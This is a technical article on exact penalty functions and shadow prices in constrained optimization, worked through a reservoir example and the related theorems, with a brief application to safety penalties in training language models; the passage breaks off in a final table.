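# Exact penalty functions: when a penalty weight acts as a hard constraint

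## Penalties, limits and shadow prices

In mathematical optimization, a penalty function is a term that lowers an optimizer's score when some measured quantity passes a limit. A hard constraint, by contrast, rules out every option beyond the limit. Designers like penalties because they leave an ordinary unconstrained problem, which plenty of software can solve. The result is less certain, however, since the optimizer can cross the limit and accept a lower score. Mathematicians call a penalty *exact* when, at some finite weight, the best choice under the penalty is also the best choice under the hard constraint. Whether that happens depends on the penalty's shape near the limit and on its weight, and the weight required depends on a quantity called the shadow price. A problem with a single variable is enough to show all of this.

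### An agent with one choice

An agent, which could be a person, a firm or a program, chooses a number x that is zero or larger. Say that x is the water it draws each day from a shared reservoir. Its reward is

R(x) = 10x − x²/2.

The derivative R′(x) = 10 − x gives the reward per unit from drawing slightly more water. It starts at 10 and falls to zero at x = 10, so with no limit the agent draws 10 and earns 50. If a limit of x ≤ 4 is added, the reward is still rising at 4, so the agent draws 4 and earns 32.

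Some vocabulary goes with this. The *objective* is whatever the agent maximizes, which so far is just R(x) and will soon be R(x) minus a penalty. A choice is *feasible* if it satisfies every limit, so here the feasible choices run from 0 to 4. The *violation* is the amount by which x exceeds the limit, and zero when it does not: drawing 7 is a violation of 3, drawing 3 is no violation. The *slack* is the unused distance below the limit, so drawing 3 leaves a slack of 1. (Most textbooks minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward. The signs flip and nothing else changes.)

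### The multiplier as a price

The classical way to handle the limit, named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is to move it into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = R(x) − λ(x − 4).

The number λ, zero or larger, is the *Lagrange multiplier*. The agent may now choose any option, but it incurs a penalty of λ for each unit above 4. It also receives λ for each unit it leaves undrawn below 4. Karlin and Rudra (2005), in *Convex Optimization and Lagrangian Duality*, describe this as the situation of a firm that can exceed a resource limit if it pays for the excess, and can rent out any of the resource it does not need.

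For any λ up to 10, the agent's best choice is x = 10 − λ. If λ is 2, it draws 8 and pays 8 for the four units over the limit. If λ is 9, it draws 1 and collects 27 for staying three units under the limit. If λ is 6, it draws exactly 4 and neither pays nor collects anything. At a price of 6, therefore, the agent stops at the limit even though nothing forbids it to draw more. Karlin and Rudra describe shadow prices this way, as the "correct" prices that leave no incentive to deviate.

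Duality is the study of the same problem from the side of whoever sets the price. Let g(λ) be the most that the agent can get, charges and payments included, when the price is λ. In the example,

g(λ) = 32 + (λ − 6)²/2.

The value of g never falls below 32, the best feasible reward, because the agent could always make its best feasible choice, keep the whole reward and perhaps collect something for slack. It therefore does at least as well under the price as under the limit. This inequality is *weak duality*, and it holds whatever the shape of R. A price-setter who wants the agent to gain as little as possible picks λ = 6, where g equals 32. When the lowest value of g equals the best feasible reward, as it does here, *strong duality* holds, and λ* denotes the price at which they are equal.

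Strong duality can fail, but it usually holds for convex problems, according to Boyd and Vandenberghe's course slides *Convex optimization problems*. In terms of rewards, a problem is convex roughly when returns diminish and any blend of two feasible choices is also feasible. Slater's condition, a standard sufficient condition for strong duality in convex problems, requires at least one choice strictly within the limit, such as x = 3 here.

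The price of 6 has a second meaning. Replace the limit of 4 by a limit b, anywhere between 0 and 10, and write V(b) for the best reward the agent can reach under it. The agent always goes up to b, so V(b) = 10b − b²/2, and the derivative at b = 4 is again 6. This is no coincidence. R′(4) is what a little more water would earn, V′(4) is what a slightly looser limit would earn, and an agent pressed against its limit would turn any extra allowance straight into water. So

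λ* = R′(4) = V′(4) = 6.

A *shadow price* gets its name because no market posts it, but the agent would be willing to pay that much, per unit, for a small relaxation of the limit. The economics tutorial *Optimization with an equality constraint* describes a government inspector who will overlook a small violation for a bribe. If an inspector in our example offered to treat 4.1 as 4, the agent's reward would rise from 32 to 32.595, so it would pay any bribe below 0.595. That is nearly the shadow price of 6 times the relaxation of 0.1.

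For larger changes in the limit, the shadow price gives a bound on the reward but no longer a good estimate. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive an inequality that in this example becomes V(b) ≤ 32 + 6(b − 4). Loosening the limit by two units, to 6, raises the reward to 42 rather than 44. Tightening it by two, to 2, lowers the reward by 14 rather than 12. The price therefore slightly overestimates the gain from loosening the limit and underestimates the loss from tightening it.

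One more fact about λ* matters for everything that follows. It is *complementary slackness*:

λ* × (4 − x*) = 0,

where x* is the agent's best feasible choice. Either the shadow price is zero or the slack is zero. The proof is a single chain. When strong duality holds,

R(x*) = g(λ*) ≥ R(x*) + λ*(4 − x*) ≥ R(x*).

The first inequality holds because g(λ*) is the most the agent can get over all choices, including x*. The second holds because neither the price nor the slack is negative. The two ends of the chain are equal, so the product of the price and the slack must be zero.

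Read in one direction, this is obvious. Give the agent a limit of 12 and it still draws 10; two units of slack remain, and a looser limit would be worth nothing to it. The other direction is the one to remember: a positive shadow price means that no slack is left. If a limit costs an optimizer anything at the margin, the optimum lies exactly on the limit, with no safety margin. Rosenberg, in *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization*, puts the same fact in terms of "active" constraints, meaning those that a choice meets with equality: roughly, a multiplier is zero unless its constraint is active. (Both can be zero at once. A limit of exactly 10 leaves no slack and costs nothing.)

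### Three penalties on the same problem

Suppose now that the designer cannot impose the limit directly and must use a penalty with some weight w instead. The penalty can take several natural forms, which behave quite differently.

The simplest penalty is a *linear charge*, w times the measured quantity itself. The agent maximizes R(x) − wx, which differs from the Lagrangian at λ = w only by the constant 4w. The constant doesn't affect the choice, so the agent draws x = 10 − w until w reaches 10 and nothing after that. Because the objective doesn't include the limit of 4, only w = 6 makes the agent draw exactly 4. At w = 5 it draws 5, which is over the limit. The charge also applies below the limit, so a weight that is too high makes the agent draw less than it is allowed to. At w = 7 it draws 3 and earns 25.5 before the charge, when it could have earned 32 at the limit.

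Under a linear charge, the agent's choice is always the best one for some limit, but that may not be the limit the designer wanted. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, a paper in operations research, calls multipliers "fail-safe" because any solution they produce solves some constrained problem. With w = 3 the agent draws 7, which is the best choice under a limit of 7. If any smaller x had earned more reward, the agent would have preferred it, because its charge would also have been lower. But the designer wanted the best choice under a limit of 4. A designer who chooses w is choosing a limit without knowing which one, unless they know R well enough to compute λ*.

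Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this complaint about deep learning, where linear penalties with fixed weights are common. They argue that a weight sets a trade-off between the task and the measured quantity, not a level, so practitioners find a usable weight by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. They also show that the right weight may not exist. Their example minimizes cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to a cap on sin x. If the cap is 0.6, the constrained solution has sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. With a linear penalty of weight below 1, the minimum is at sin x = 1, which violates the cap. With a weight above 1, it is at sin x = 0, far below the cap, where cos x = 1. No weight gives sin x = 0.6, and even the multiplier, 0.75, gives sin x = 1. The returns in this problem do not diminish as convexity requires, so the penalized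 minimum is always at one extreme or the other.

A *hinge penalty*, w × max(0, x − 4), applies only to the amount over the limit. Up to 4, the penalty is zero and slack earns no reward, so the agent has no reason to stop short. Past 4, additional water adds reward at a rate of 10 − x, which is 6 at the limit, and adds penalty at a rate of w. If w is less than 6, the agent gains by crossing the limit and continues until x = 10 − w, just as under the linear charge. If w is 6 or more, any water over the limit would add more penalty than reward, so the agent stays at 4 with a reward of 32, whether w is 6, 60 or 6,000. The hinge penalty is therefore exact, with a threshold weight w* of 6, equal to the shadow price.

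So the designer only has to choose a weight above a threshold, rather than find an exact value. This works because the penalty has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from 0 to w, and any marginal reward between those two values keeps the agent at the limit. The hinge also fixes the cosine example, where any weight above 2 puts the optimizer at sin x = 0.6. That threshold is well above the multiplier of 0.75, so the threshold can't be assumed to equal the shadow price outside well-behaved problems.

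Setting the weight below the threshold can have worse effects than the water example suggests. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* considers the simpler problem of minimizing x subject to x being at least 1. A hinge weight above 1 puts the minimum at 1. With a weight below 1 there is no minimum, because each step further past the limit reduces x by more than it increases the penalty. In the reservoir, diminishing returns eventually stop the agent even when the weight is too small, but when returns are constant, as they are here, there is no point at which going further stops being worthwhile.

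The third candidate is a *squared penalty*, (w/2) times the square of the violation. Engineers often prefer it because it is smooth, and standard methods that rely on derivatives handle smooth functions well. Here the smoothness is the defect. The marginal charge for a violation v is wv, which is zero at the limit and grows from there, while the marginal reward at the limit is 6. The first sliver of violation is therefore always worth taking. The agent stops where the two balance, at 6 − v = wv, which gives a violation of

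v = 6/(1 + w).

That is 1 at w = 5, 0.1 at w = 59 and 0.01 at w = 599, and it is never zero. *Constrained Optimization Algorithms*, a set of worked examples, contains a two-variable problem with the same pattern. The solution is the origin, but a squared penalty of weight ρ leaves both coordinates at −1/(1 + 2ρ), which is on the wrong side of the limit for every finite ρ.

A squared penalty does still reveal the shadow price. In the reservoir example, weight times violation is 6w/(1 + w), which is 5.9 at w = 59 and approaches 6 from below as w grows. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* proves more generally that, for equality constraints and under suitable conditions, weight times violation converges to the multiplier (up to a sign convention) as the weight grows without bound. The chapter also explains that, with several variables, a huge weight makes the objective extremely steep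 in some directions and leaves it gentle in others, which makes many numerical methods perform poorly.

The table gives the agent's choice of x under each penalty.

| Weight w | Linear charge | Hinge penalty | Squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.86 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 4.55 |
| 59 | 0 | 4 | 4.10 |
| 599 | 0 | 4 | 4.01 |

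Comparisons along a row are of limited use because the weights have different units. The weight is in reward per unit of water for the linear charge and the hinge, but in reward per squared unit for the squared penalty. The agreement at w = 5 is therefore a coincidence. At w = 2 the squared penalty holds the agent closer to the limit than the hinge does, because squaring makes the penalty steep for large violations and weak only near the limit.

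### Setting a price or setting a limit

As long as R stays fixed and known, the agent draws the same amount of water under a linear charge of 6 as under a limit of 4. This is no longer true if R changes. Suppose a dry season makes water more valuable, and the reward becomes 12x − x²/2. Under the limit, the agent still draws 4, and the shadow price rises to 8. Under the charge, it now draws 6, because a linear charge fixes the marginal value of water and lets the quantity change.

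The hinge penalty can act as either a limit or a price. A weight of 6 was just enough to keep the agent's water use to 4 units before the dry season, but now the agent accepts the penalty and uses two units more. A weight of 20 is still well above what is needed to enforce the limit. The formula has the same form in both cases, so the designer can only distinguish them by comparing the weight with the shadow price, which depends on the reward and may never have been calculated.

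Legal scholars similarly distinguish prices from sanctions, as in Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). The teaching site Living Economics explains the distinction with traffic tickets. A price is the cost of doing something permitted, and a sanction is a punishment for doing something forbidden. Many people treat a parking fine as the price of a convenience, but a fine for drunk driving is not supposed to be the price of driving drunk. This difference in meaning doesn't affect an optimizer that only maximizes its objective unless it changes the numbers the optimizer works with.

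A price is often the right tool. If the reservoir's owner is willing to give up more water whenever someone values it at 6 or above, a charge of 6 is enough and a cap of 4 would be wasteful. Ramirez and colleagues accept this. They recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, and constraints only for requirements that are not negotiable. Their criticism applies to fixed charges on the measured quantity, not to penalties on the violation, such as the hinge.

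Ramirez and colleagues criticize objectives that subtract a fixed weight times some measure of harm from a task reward, a form often used to train AI systems. Their example is a language model that is required to produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few because they modestly increase helpfulness. A fixed weight can work somewhat better in this case than their general argument implies. When the limit is zero and the measured quantity cannot be negative, the violation equals the quantity, so the linear charge and the hinge penalty are the same function. In the reservoir example, a ban on drawing any water has a shadow price of R′(0) = 10, and a linear charge of 10 or more enforces it exactly. A fixed weight on unsafe responses could likewise act as a ban if it were larger than the gain in helpfulness from the first unsafe response, and if the measure caught every unsafe response.

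But someone has to check that the weight is larger than the shadow price, and people who choose weights by trying a value, looking at how the model performs and adjusting have little reason to check. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a weight relaxes a requirement, just as raising the limit would, yet it can pass for routine tuning. The designer who wrote "minus w times unsafe responses" most likely meant that there should be none. If w is below the shadow price, though, an unsafe response still raises the total score whenever it adds more than w to the rest of the objective.

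## What the exact penalty theorems prove

In the reservoir example, a hinge penalty acts as a hard limit once its weight reaches the shadow price of 6. We could find that threshold just by comparing two slopes because the problem has one variable and one limit. The exact penalty theorems cover any number of variables and limits, and they give the threshold the weight must exceed when there are several shadow prices.

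### From big-M to a theorem

People were using exact penalties before anyone had proved much about them. In linear programming, where the objective and all the limits are linear, the standard algorithm needs a feasible choice to start from, which may be hard to find. The *big-M method* provides one by adding artificial variables. In the reservoir example, it would replace the limit x ≤ 4 with x ≤ 4 + z, where z is zero or larger, and subtract Mz from the objective for some large number M. Any x is then allowed if z is large enough. Since raising z lowers the objective, the agent chooses the smallest z that x allows, which equals the violation of the original limit. The amount subtracted is therefore M times the violation, which is a hinge penalty of weight M.

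Mangasarian stated this equivalence as a general lemma in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization* (1983) and omitted the proof as elementary. Users of the method had always known to make M "sufficiently large", but he remarked that nobody seemed to have published how large, even for linear programs.

This history of the theorems comes mostly from Burke's *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (1991). His earliest reference for big-M is a 1953 textbook by Charnes, Cooper and Henderson, and he was unsure whether the method inspired the later work. The first theorem he found for nonlinear problems is in Eremin's *The method of “penalties” in convex programming* (1967). (Some citations, including Burke's, give 1966, the year Eremin submitted the paper.) Eremin showed that in a convex problem, if the weight is above a bound set by the Lagrange multipliers, the best feasible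 choice is also an optimum of the penalized problem.

At almost the same time, Zangwill published *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions*, which presented the penalty as an algorithm. When returns diminish, one unconstrained maximization, or at most a finite sequence of them, solves the constrained problem. Zangwill computed a sufficient weight from a choice strictly inside the limits, without assuming that multipliers exist. Burke therefore considers his result somewhat deeper than Eremin's.

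Pietrzykowski extended the idea to non-convex problems in 1969, but only for local optima. Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, weakened his conditions and covered a family of penalty functions. Burke calls theirs perhaps the most widely cited paper on the subject. His own paper reverses the argument by deriving the theory of multipliers from exact penalties. He proved that, for convex problems under some technical conditions, some finite weight makes the penalty exact if and only if multipliers exist.

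### The convex theorem and its proof

Let the agent choose x, which may now be a long list of numbers, subject to m limits. Write eᵢ(x) for the i-th measured quantity minus its limit, so that a positive value is a violation and a negative value is slack. In the reservoir there is one limit, and e(x) = x − 4. The violation of limit i is vᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ(x)), and v(x) is the sum of all the violations. With summed hinge penalties, the agent maximizes

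P_w(x) = R(x) − w v(x).

Mangasarian's theorem, stated in terms of rewards, applies to a convex problem that has a best feasible choice x* and optimal multipliers λ₁*, …, λₘ*. If w is larger than the largest multiplier, the choices that maximize P_w are exactly the best feasible choices. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper, gives the version for a single limit, where w only has to exceed λ*.

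To ensure that multipliers exist, Mangasarian uses a relaxed form of Slater's condition, which requires some point x to satisfy every constraint, with slack in each nonlinear one. A problem with only linear constraints therefore needs no slack.

The proof needs one fact about the multipliers, the *saddle-point inequality*:

R(x) − Σ λᵢ* eᵢ(x) ≤ R(x*) for every x.

This is strong duality. With the right multipliers as per-unit rates, an agent penalized for every excess and credited for all its slack still can't get more than R(x*).

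The first half of the proof shows that x* maximizes the penalized objective. Let u be the largest multiplier. For any x at all,

R(x) ≤ R(x*) + Σ λᵢ* eᵢ(x) ≤ R(x*) + Σ λᵢ* vᵢ(x) ≤ R(x*) + u v(x).

The first inequality is the saddle-point inequality rearranged. The second holds because a violation equals the excess above the limit and is zero below it, where the excess is negative, so the violation is never smaller than the excess. The third replaces every multiplier by the largest one. Subtracting w v(x) from both ends gives P_w(x) ≤ R(x*) if w is at least u. Since x* has no violation, R(x*) equals P_w(x*), so no choice scores higher than x*. In the reservoir, drawing 7 earns 45.5, which is less than 32 + 6 × 3 = 50, so a penalty of 6 per unit of violation more than cancels the gain.

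That leaves open whether some other choice, one that breaks a limit, scores just as well as x*. To rule this out, compare two weights. Let w be strictly larger than u, and let x̂ be any choice that maximizes P_w. Then

R(x̂) − w v(x̂) ≥ R(x*), because x̂ is at least as good as x* at weight w, and

R(x*) ≥ R(x̂) − u v(x̂), because x* is at least as good as x̂ at weight u.

Combining the two inequalities gives (w − u) v(x̂) ≤ 0. Since w − u is positive and a violation can't be negative, v(x̂) must be zero, so x̂ is feasible. The penalty is zero for every feasible choice, so a choice that maximizes P_w also has the highest reward of any feasible choice.

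The last step is useful on its own because it requires neither convexity nor knowledge of the threshold. If the true maximizer of a penalized objective is feasible, it is a best feasible choice, whatever the weight. A designer can therefore try a weight and check whether the result is feasible, provided that the optimizer has found the true maximum and the violations were measured correctly.

### At the threshold, and above it

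When w equals u exactly, only the first half of the proof still works. The best feasible choice remains optimal, but choices that break the limit may tie with it. In the textbook problem of minimizing x subject to x ≥ 1, with a hinge weight of exactly 1, each step below 1 lowers x by as much as it raises the penalty. Every x from 1 downwards therefore has the same score, and an optimizer could return any of them. The reservoir has no such tie at w = 6, because the marginal reward falls below 6 as soon as the agent passes the limit. Burke credits Bertsekas with separating the two cases in 1975. A slope equal to the multiplier is enough to keep x* optimal, but excluding every infeasible point is guaranteed only when the slope is strictly larger.

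A shorter proof also gives more information about what happens above the threshold. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, propose a way of fine-tuning language models with hinge penalties, and they let each limit have its own weight wᵢ. In terms of rewards, their inequality is

R(x) − Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x) ≤ R(x*) − Σ (wᵢ − λᵢ*) vᵢ(x).

For each unit by which the agent exceeds limit i, its score falls at least wᵢ − λᵢ* below the best feasible reward. If every weight exceeds its multiplier, any violation therefore gives a strictly lower score, which proves both halves of the theorem. In the reservoir example with w = 10, drawing 5 units gives a reward of 37.5 and a penalty of 10. The score is 27.5, which is below the inequality's upper bound of 28.

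### Several limits and the dual norm

When there is more than one limit, the threshold depends on how the designer combines the violations into one penalty. Suppose the agent can also draw y from a second reservoir, for an additional reward of 5y − y²/2. Without a limit it would draw 5. The limit is 3, where the marginal reward is 5 − 3 = 2. The two multipliers are therefore 6 and 2, and the best feasible reward is 32 + 10.5 = 42.5.

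If the penalty adds up the violations, each reservoir can be considered separately. The first limit holds from a weight of 6 and the second from a weight of 2, so a common weight has to exceed the larger multiplier, 6. At w = 3 the agent takes 7 from the first reservoir, which is over the limit, but keeps to the limit of 3 in the second.

Suppose instead that the penalty is w times the largest violation. At w = 3 the agent again takes 7 from the first reservoir, but now it also takes its full 5 from the second, because a violation of 2 there adds nothing to the penalty for the violation of 3 at the first. Even a weight of 7, which is above both multipliers, fails, because overdrawing both reservoirs by half a unit adds 3.75 to the reward and only 3.5 to the penalty. When the agent exceeds both limits by the same tiny amount, its reward rises by 6 + 2 = 8 per unit of largest violation, so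 w must exceed 8, the sum of the multipliers.

Han and Mangasarian's general rule covers both cases. A *norm* measures the overall size of a list of numbers, such as the sum of their absolute values or the largest absolute value. If the penalty is w times a norm of the violations, the threshold for w is the *dual norm* of the multipliers, which is the largest possible value of Σ λᵢ* vᵢ over all lists v whose norm is 1. This is the most the agent can gain from one unit of penalized violation. If the penalty sums the violations, the agent gains most by putting the whole unit on the limit with the highest shadow price, so the threshold is that price. If the penalty counts only the worst violation, the agent can break every limit by one unit and be penalized for only one, so the threshold is the sum of the shadow prices.

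| The penalty charges for | Threshold weight | With multipliers 6 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sum of the violations | Largest multiplier | 6 |
| The square root of the sum of their squares | Square root of the sum of the squared multipliers | 6.32 |
| The worst violation | Sum of the multipliers | 8 |
| The average of the violations | Number of limits × largest multiplier | 12 |

The difference between these rules grows with the number of limits. With a hundred limits whose multipliers are all 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for a penalty on the sum of the violations, but 50 for a penalty on the worst violation or the average. Averaging is easy to overlook because it is routine in machine learning code. The penalty that Wang and colleagues use in training averages over up to 45 limits at each position in the text. Their main experiments use an overall weight of 1, which can therefore amount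 to a weight of only 1/45 on each limit.

Separate weights avoid some of this. In the two-reservoir problem, weights of 7 and 3 are enough, so the two limits don't both need a weight of 7. Separate weights also help when the limits are in different units, since a single weight is unlikely to suit both a unit of water and a unit of noise.

The multipliers need not be unique, and when they aren't, the smallest threshold they allow applies. If a designer enters the limit x ≤ 4 twice, any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 6 are optimal, including 6 and 0. Burke's version of the theorem uses the optimal multipliers with the smallest dual norm. For a summed penalty these are 3 and 3, which give a threshold of 3. This is correct because the penalty counts each unit of excess twice, so a weight of 3 penalizes the agent by 6 per unit.

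### Why the penalty needs a kink

Han and Mangasarian allow penalties of the form w × Q(v), where v is the size of the violation and Q determines how the penalty grows with v. Q must be zero at zero and positive everywhere else, with a positive, finite slope at zero. In a convex problem with a convex Q, the threshold for w is the dual norm of the multipliers divided by that slope.

For the hinge, Q(v) = v, the slope at zero is 1 and the reservoir's threshold is 6. For Q(v) = v + v², the slope at zero is still 1, so the threshold is still 6, although large violations are penalized much more heavily. For the squared penalty, Q(v) = v², the slope at zero is 0, and dividing 6 by 0 gives no finite threshold. Han and Mangasarian point out that the squared penalty violates the condition that the slope at zero be positive.

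*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives a short argument, for an equality constraint, that rules out every smooth penalty on the violation, not just the squared one. A penalty is lowest where there is no violation, and a smooth function has zero slope at its lowest point, so the penalty has zero slope at the constrained solution. That solution can therefore be an optimum of the penalized objective only if the original objective is also flat there, which in general it isn't. The exception is a limit that doesn't worsen the best achievable objective value, such as a limit of 12 in the reservoir example.

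Convexity of Q matters because it keeps the slope from falling below its starting value, so the penalty for a large violation is at least as high as the hinge's. Without convexity, the slope at zero guarantees only that small violations don't benefit the agent. Suppose the designer caps the penalty, so that it rises at a rate of w for the first unit of violation and then stays constant. At w = 7 the agent has no reason to exceed the limit slightly, but taking 10 gives it 18 more reward than staying at the limit, for a penalty of only 7. The capped penalty needs a weight of at least 18, three times the hinge's threshold.

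The objective has no derivative at the kink, which is exactly where the solution lies. Burke describes a long controversy over these penalties, partly because the kink can prevent an algorithm from converging quickly near the solution. One remedy is the big-M formulation, which replaces the kink with an extra variable and ordinary constraints.

Another way is to supply the missing slope separately. The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a linear term, whose slope is an estimated multiplier λ, to a squared penalty. In the reservoir example, the agent then exceeds the limit by (6 − λ)/(1 + w). If w = 5, the squared penalty alone leaves a violation of 1. Adding a linear term with slope 5 reduces the violation to 1/6, and a slope of 6 removes it. So a smooth objective can give the exact answer at a finite weight, but only if it already includes the shadow price, here 6.

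### Finding a sufficient weight without the shadow price

A hinge penalty requires less knowledge, because any upper bound on the shadow price will do. Such a bound is often available. Take any choice x₁ that leaves some slack, and put it into the saddle-point inequality. With a single limit and slack s₁, the inequality becomes R(x₁) + λ*s₁ ≤ R(x*), so

λ* ≤ (R(x*) − R(x₁)) / s₁.

The right-hand side is the average gain per unit from using up the slack. When returns diminish, that average is at least the gain from the last unit, which is the shadow price. In the reservoir example, drawing nothing earns 0 and leaves a slack of 4, so the bound is 32/4 = 8, which we can calculate without differentiating R. Any hinge weight above 8 therefore works.

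Zangwill's original formula is the same except that it adds 1 to the numerator, which would give 33/4 = 8.25. Mangasarian showed that the extra 1 is unnecessary.

The formula contains R(x*), the best feasible reward, which is unknown until the problem is solved. Mangasarian replaces it with an upper bound. An agent with no limit earns a reward of 50, so the best feasible reward is at most 50, and the bound on the shadow price becomes 50/4 = 12.5. This is about twice the true threshold, but a hinge with a weight of 13 has the same optimum as one with a weight of 6.

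The best choice of x₁ depends on how much the designer knows, as the table shows.

| x₁ | Slack | Reward at x₁ | Bound on λ*, best feasible reward known (32) | Bound on λ*, only the ceiling known (50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 25.5 | 6.5 | 24.5 |
| 3.9 | 0.1 | 31.395 | 6.05 | 186.05 |

A point close to the limit gives a nearly perfect estimate if the best feasible reward is known. Otherwise, a point far inside the limit is much better, because the error of 18 in the numerator is divided by the slack, which shrinks as the point approaches the limit.

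With several limits, dividing by the smallest slack at x₁ gives a bound on the *sum* of the multipliers. A weight above this bound is therefore sufficient whether the penalty applies to the summed violations or to the worst violation, though it can be larger than necessary. In the two-reservoir problem, drawing nothing leaves slacks of 4 and 3, so the bound is 42.5/3, or about 14.2, while the multipliers add up to 8. *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) uses a bound of this type to set the weight in a current algorithm. Its penalty averages the violations over m limits, so the sufficient weight includes a factor of m.

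The method fails when no choice leaves any slack, because the formula then divides by zero. Mangasarian derived a replacement for linear constraints, but it involves a maximum over many combinations of constraints, which he conceded may be difficult to compute.

### What the proofs take for granted

Everything above depends on the saddle-point inequality. Convexity matters mainly because, together with Slater's condition or a similar condition, it guarantees that inequality. Wang and colleagues assume the inequality directly rather than convexity, so their result also covers non-convex problems that satisfy it. But the inequality has to hold for every possible x, and in a non-convex problem nobody can usually check that.

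When it fails, the formulas can be badly wrong with no sign of error. In the earlier example of minimizing cos x with sin x capped at 0.6, the choice x = 0 leaves a slack of 0.6 and is worse than the constrained optimum by 0.2, so the formula gives a bound of 0.2/0.6, or one third. But the multiplier is 0.75, and the hinge weight needed is 2. If a designer trusted the formula and set the weight to 1, for an apparent threefold margin, the optimizer would go to sin x = 1.

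The theorems also describe the exact maximum of the penalized objective, but real optimizers stop near it. In a convex problem, the inequality from Wang and colleagues limits the resulting violation. If the optimizer's score is within ε of the best possible, and w is the common weight on all the limits, the total violation is at most ε/(w − u). In the reservoir, a score within 0.5 of the optimum allows a violation of up to 1 at w = 6, where the formula gives no bound, and of about 0.24 at w = 8, where the formula gives 0.25. It is therefore useful to set the weight above the threshold by some margin, even though the exact theorem doesn't require it. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* warns that an excessively large weight makes the penalized objective hard to optimize and may lead to many more iterations.

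Neural network training fits the theorem less closely, because it is not guaranteed to get near the global maximum. Wang and colleagues fixed their weight before training, without deriving it from multipliers. They say that a finite weight can leave some violations in the trained model, since any update may push a quantity that was within its limit back over it.

Finally, the penalty applies to the measured violation, v(x). If the reservoir's meter registers only half of any excess, the penalty is w/2 for each excess unit the agent takes, and the threshold weight doubles to 12. If the agent can draw water through an unmetered pipe, that water carries no penalty at any weight. The theorem still holds, but the penalty limits only the meter reading.

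## What makes the threshold weight larger, or infinite

In a convex problem, the Lagrange multipliers determine how large the weight of a hinge penalty has to be. In other problems, they can be much too low. The cosine example needed a weight of 2, although its multiplier was 0.75. A more general formula that doesn't use multipliers explains the difference.

### The largest gain per unit of violation

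Let R* be the best feasible reward, and let x be any option that breaks the limit, with violation v(x). Under a hinge penalty of weight w, this option scores R(x) − w v(x). It fails to beat the best feasible choice if

R(x) − w v(x) ≤ R*, or equivalently w ≥ (R(x) − R*) / v(x).

The fraction is the option's extra reward per unit of violation. The weight has to be at least this large for every infeasible option, so the threshold weight is the largest of these fractions:

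w* = the largest value of (R(x) − R*) / v(x) over all infeasible x.

Strictly speaking, w* is the supremum of the fractions, the smallest number that none of them exceeds, because they may approach it without reaching it. If they are all negative, w* is zero. At any weight above w*, every infeasible option scores less than R*. In *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018), Dolgopolik proved that a penalty is exact if and only if this supremum is finite. In *Exact Penalty Functions in Optimization with Unbounded Constraint Sets* (2025), Jiao, Pham and Nguyen proved much the same without assuming that the reward is continuous or that a best feasible choice exists.

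In the reservoir example, an agent that exceeds the limit of 4 by v earns 32 + 6v − v²/2. Its extra reward per unit of violation is therefore

(6v − v²/2) / v = 6 − v/2.

The gain per unit over the limit is 3 if the agent draws 10 units of water, 5.5 if it draws 5, and 5.995 if it draws 4.01. Each further unit of water adds less than the one before, so the gain per unit is largest for the smallest violations, and the threshold is 6, the same as the shadow price.

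The formula works for any measure of violation. For the capped penalty, it gives the same threshold of 18 as before.

On a plot of the best reward V(b) against the limit b, the threshold weight is the slope of the steepest straight line from the point at the actual limit to any point further right. The shadow price is the slope of the curve at the actual limit. With diminishing returns, the curve doesn't get steeper to the right of that point, so the two slopes are equal. If the curve gets steeper further out, or jumps, the threshold weight can be larger than the shadow price.

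### Options far beyond the limit

Take the cosine problem again, which minimizes cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees (π/2), and cap sin x at 0.5. The best feasible choice is x = 30 degrees, where cos x is 0.866. Just past the cap, cos x falls by 0.577 for each unit by which sin x exceeds it, and this is the multiplier. Further out, the gain per unit is larger. At 90 degrees, cos x has fallen by the full 0.866 for a violation of 0.5, a ratio of √3, or about 1.732. No other option does better, so the hinge needs a weight of 1.732, three times the multiplier. (A linear charge still fails at every weight.)

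Suppose the designer picks a weight of 1, between the two numbers. As x moves up from 30 degrees, the penalized objective first gets worse, rising from 0.866 to 0.914 at 45 degrees. It then falls to 0.866 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at 90 degrees. An optimizer that tries only small changes stays at the cap, while one that searches the whole range goes to 90 degrees, as it would without the cap.

The best feasible choice beats every other option in some neighbourhood of it when the weight is above the *local threshold*, and beats all other options when the weight is above the *global threshold*, w*. Dolgopolik showed that the local threshold comes from the same ratio, restricted to options closer and closer to the best feasible choice. Here the local threshold is 0.577. In convex problems the two thresholds are equal, so the distinction didn't matter in the reservoir example.

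The size of the neighbourhood depends on the weight. In this example, with a weight w between 0.577 and 1.732, the best feasible choice beats every option within 2 arctan(w) − 60 degrees of it. This distance is 30 degrees at w = 1, about 53 degrees at w = 1.5, and 60 degrees at w = 1.732, which covers the rest of the range. Dolgopolik (2025), in *Exact penalty functions and global saddle points of augmented Lagrangians*, calls it the radius of local exactness and remarks that nobody seems to have studied it properly. It matters in practice because a designer who sees an optimizer stop at the limit can conclude only that the weight is large enough for the distance the optimizer searched.

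The gap between the two thresholds depends on the cap:

| Cap on sin x | Multiplier (local threshold) | Global threshold | Global ÷ local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 11 |
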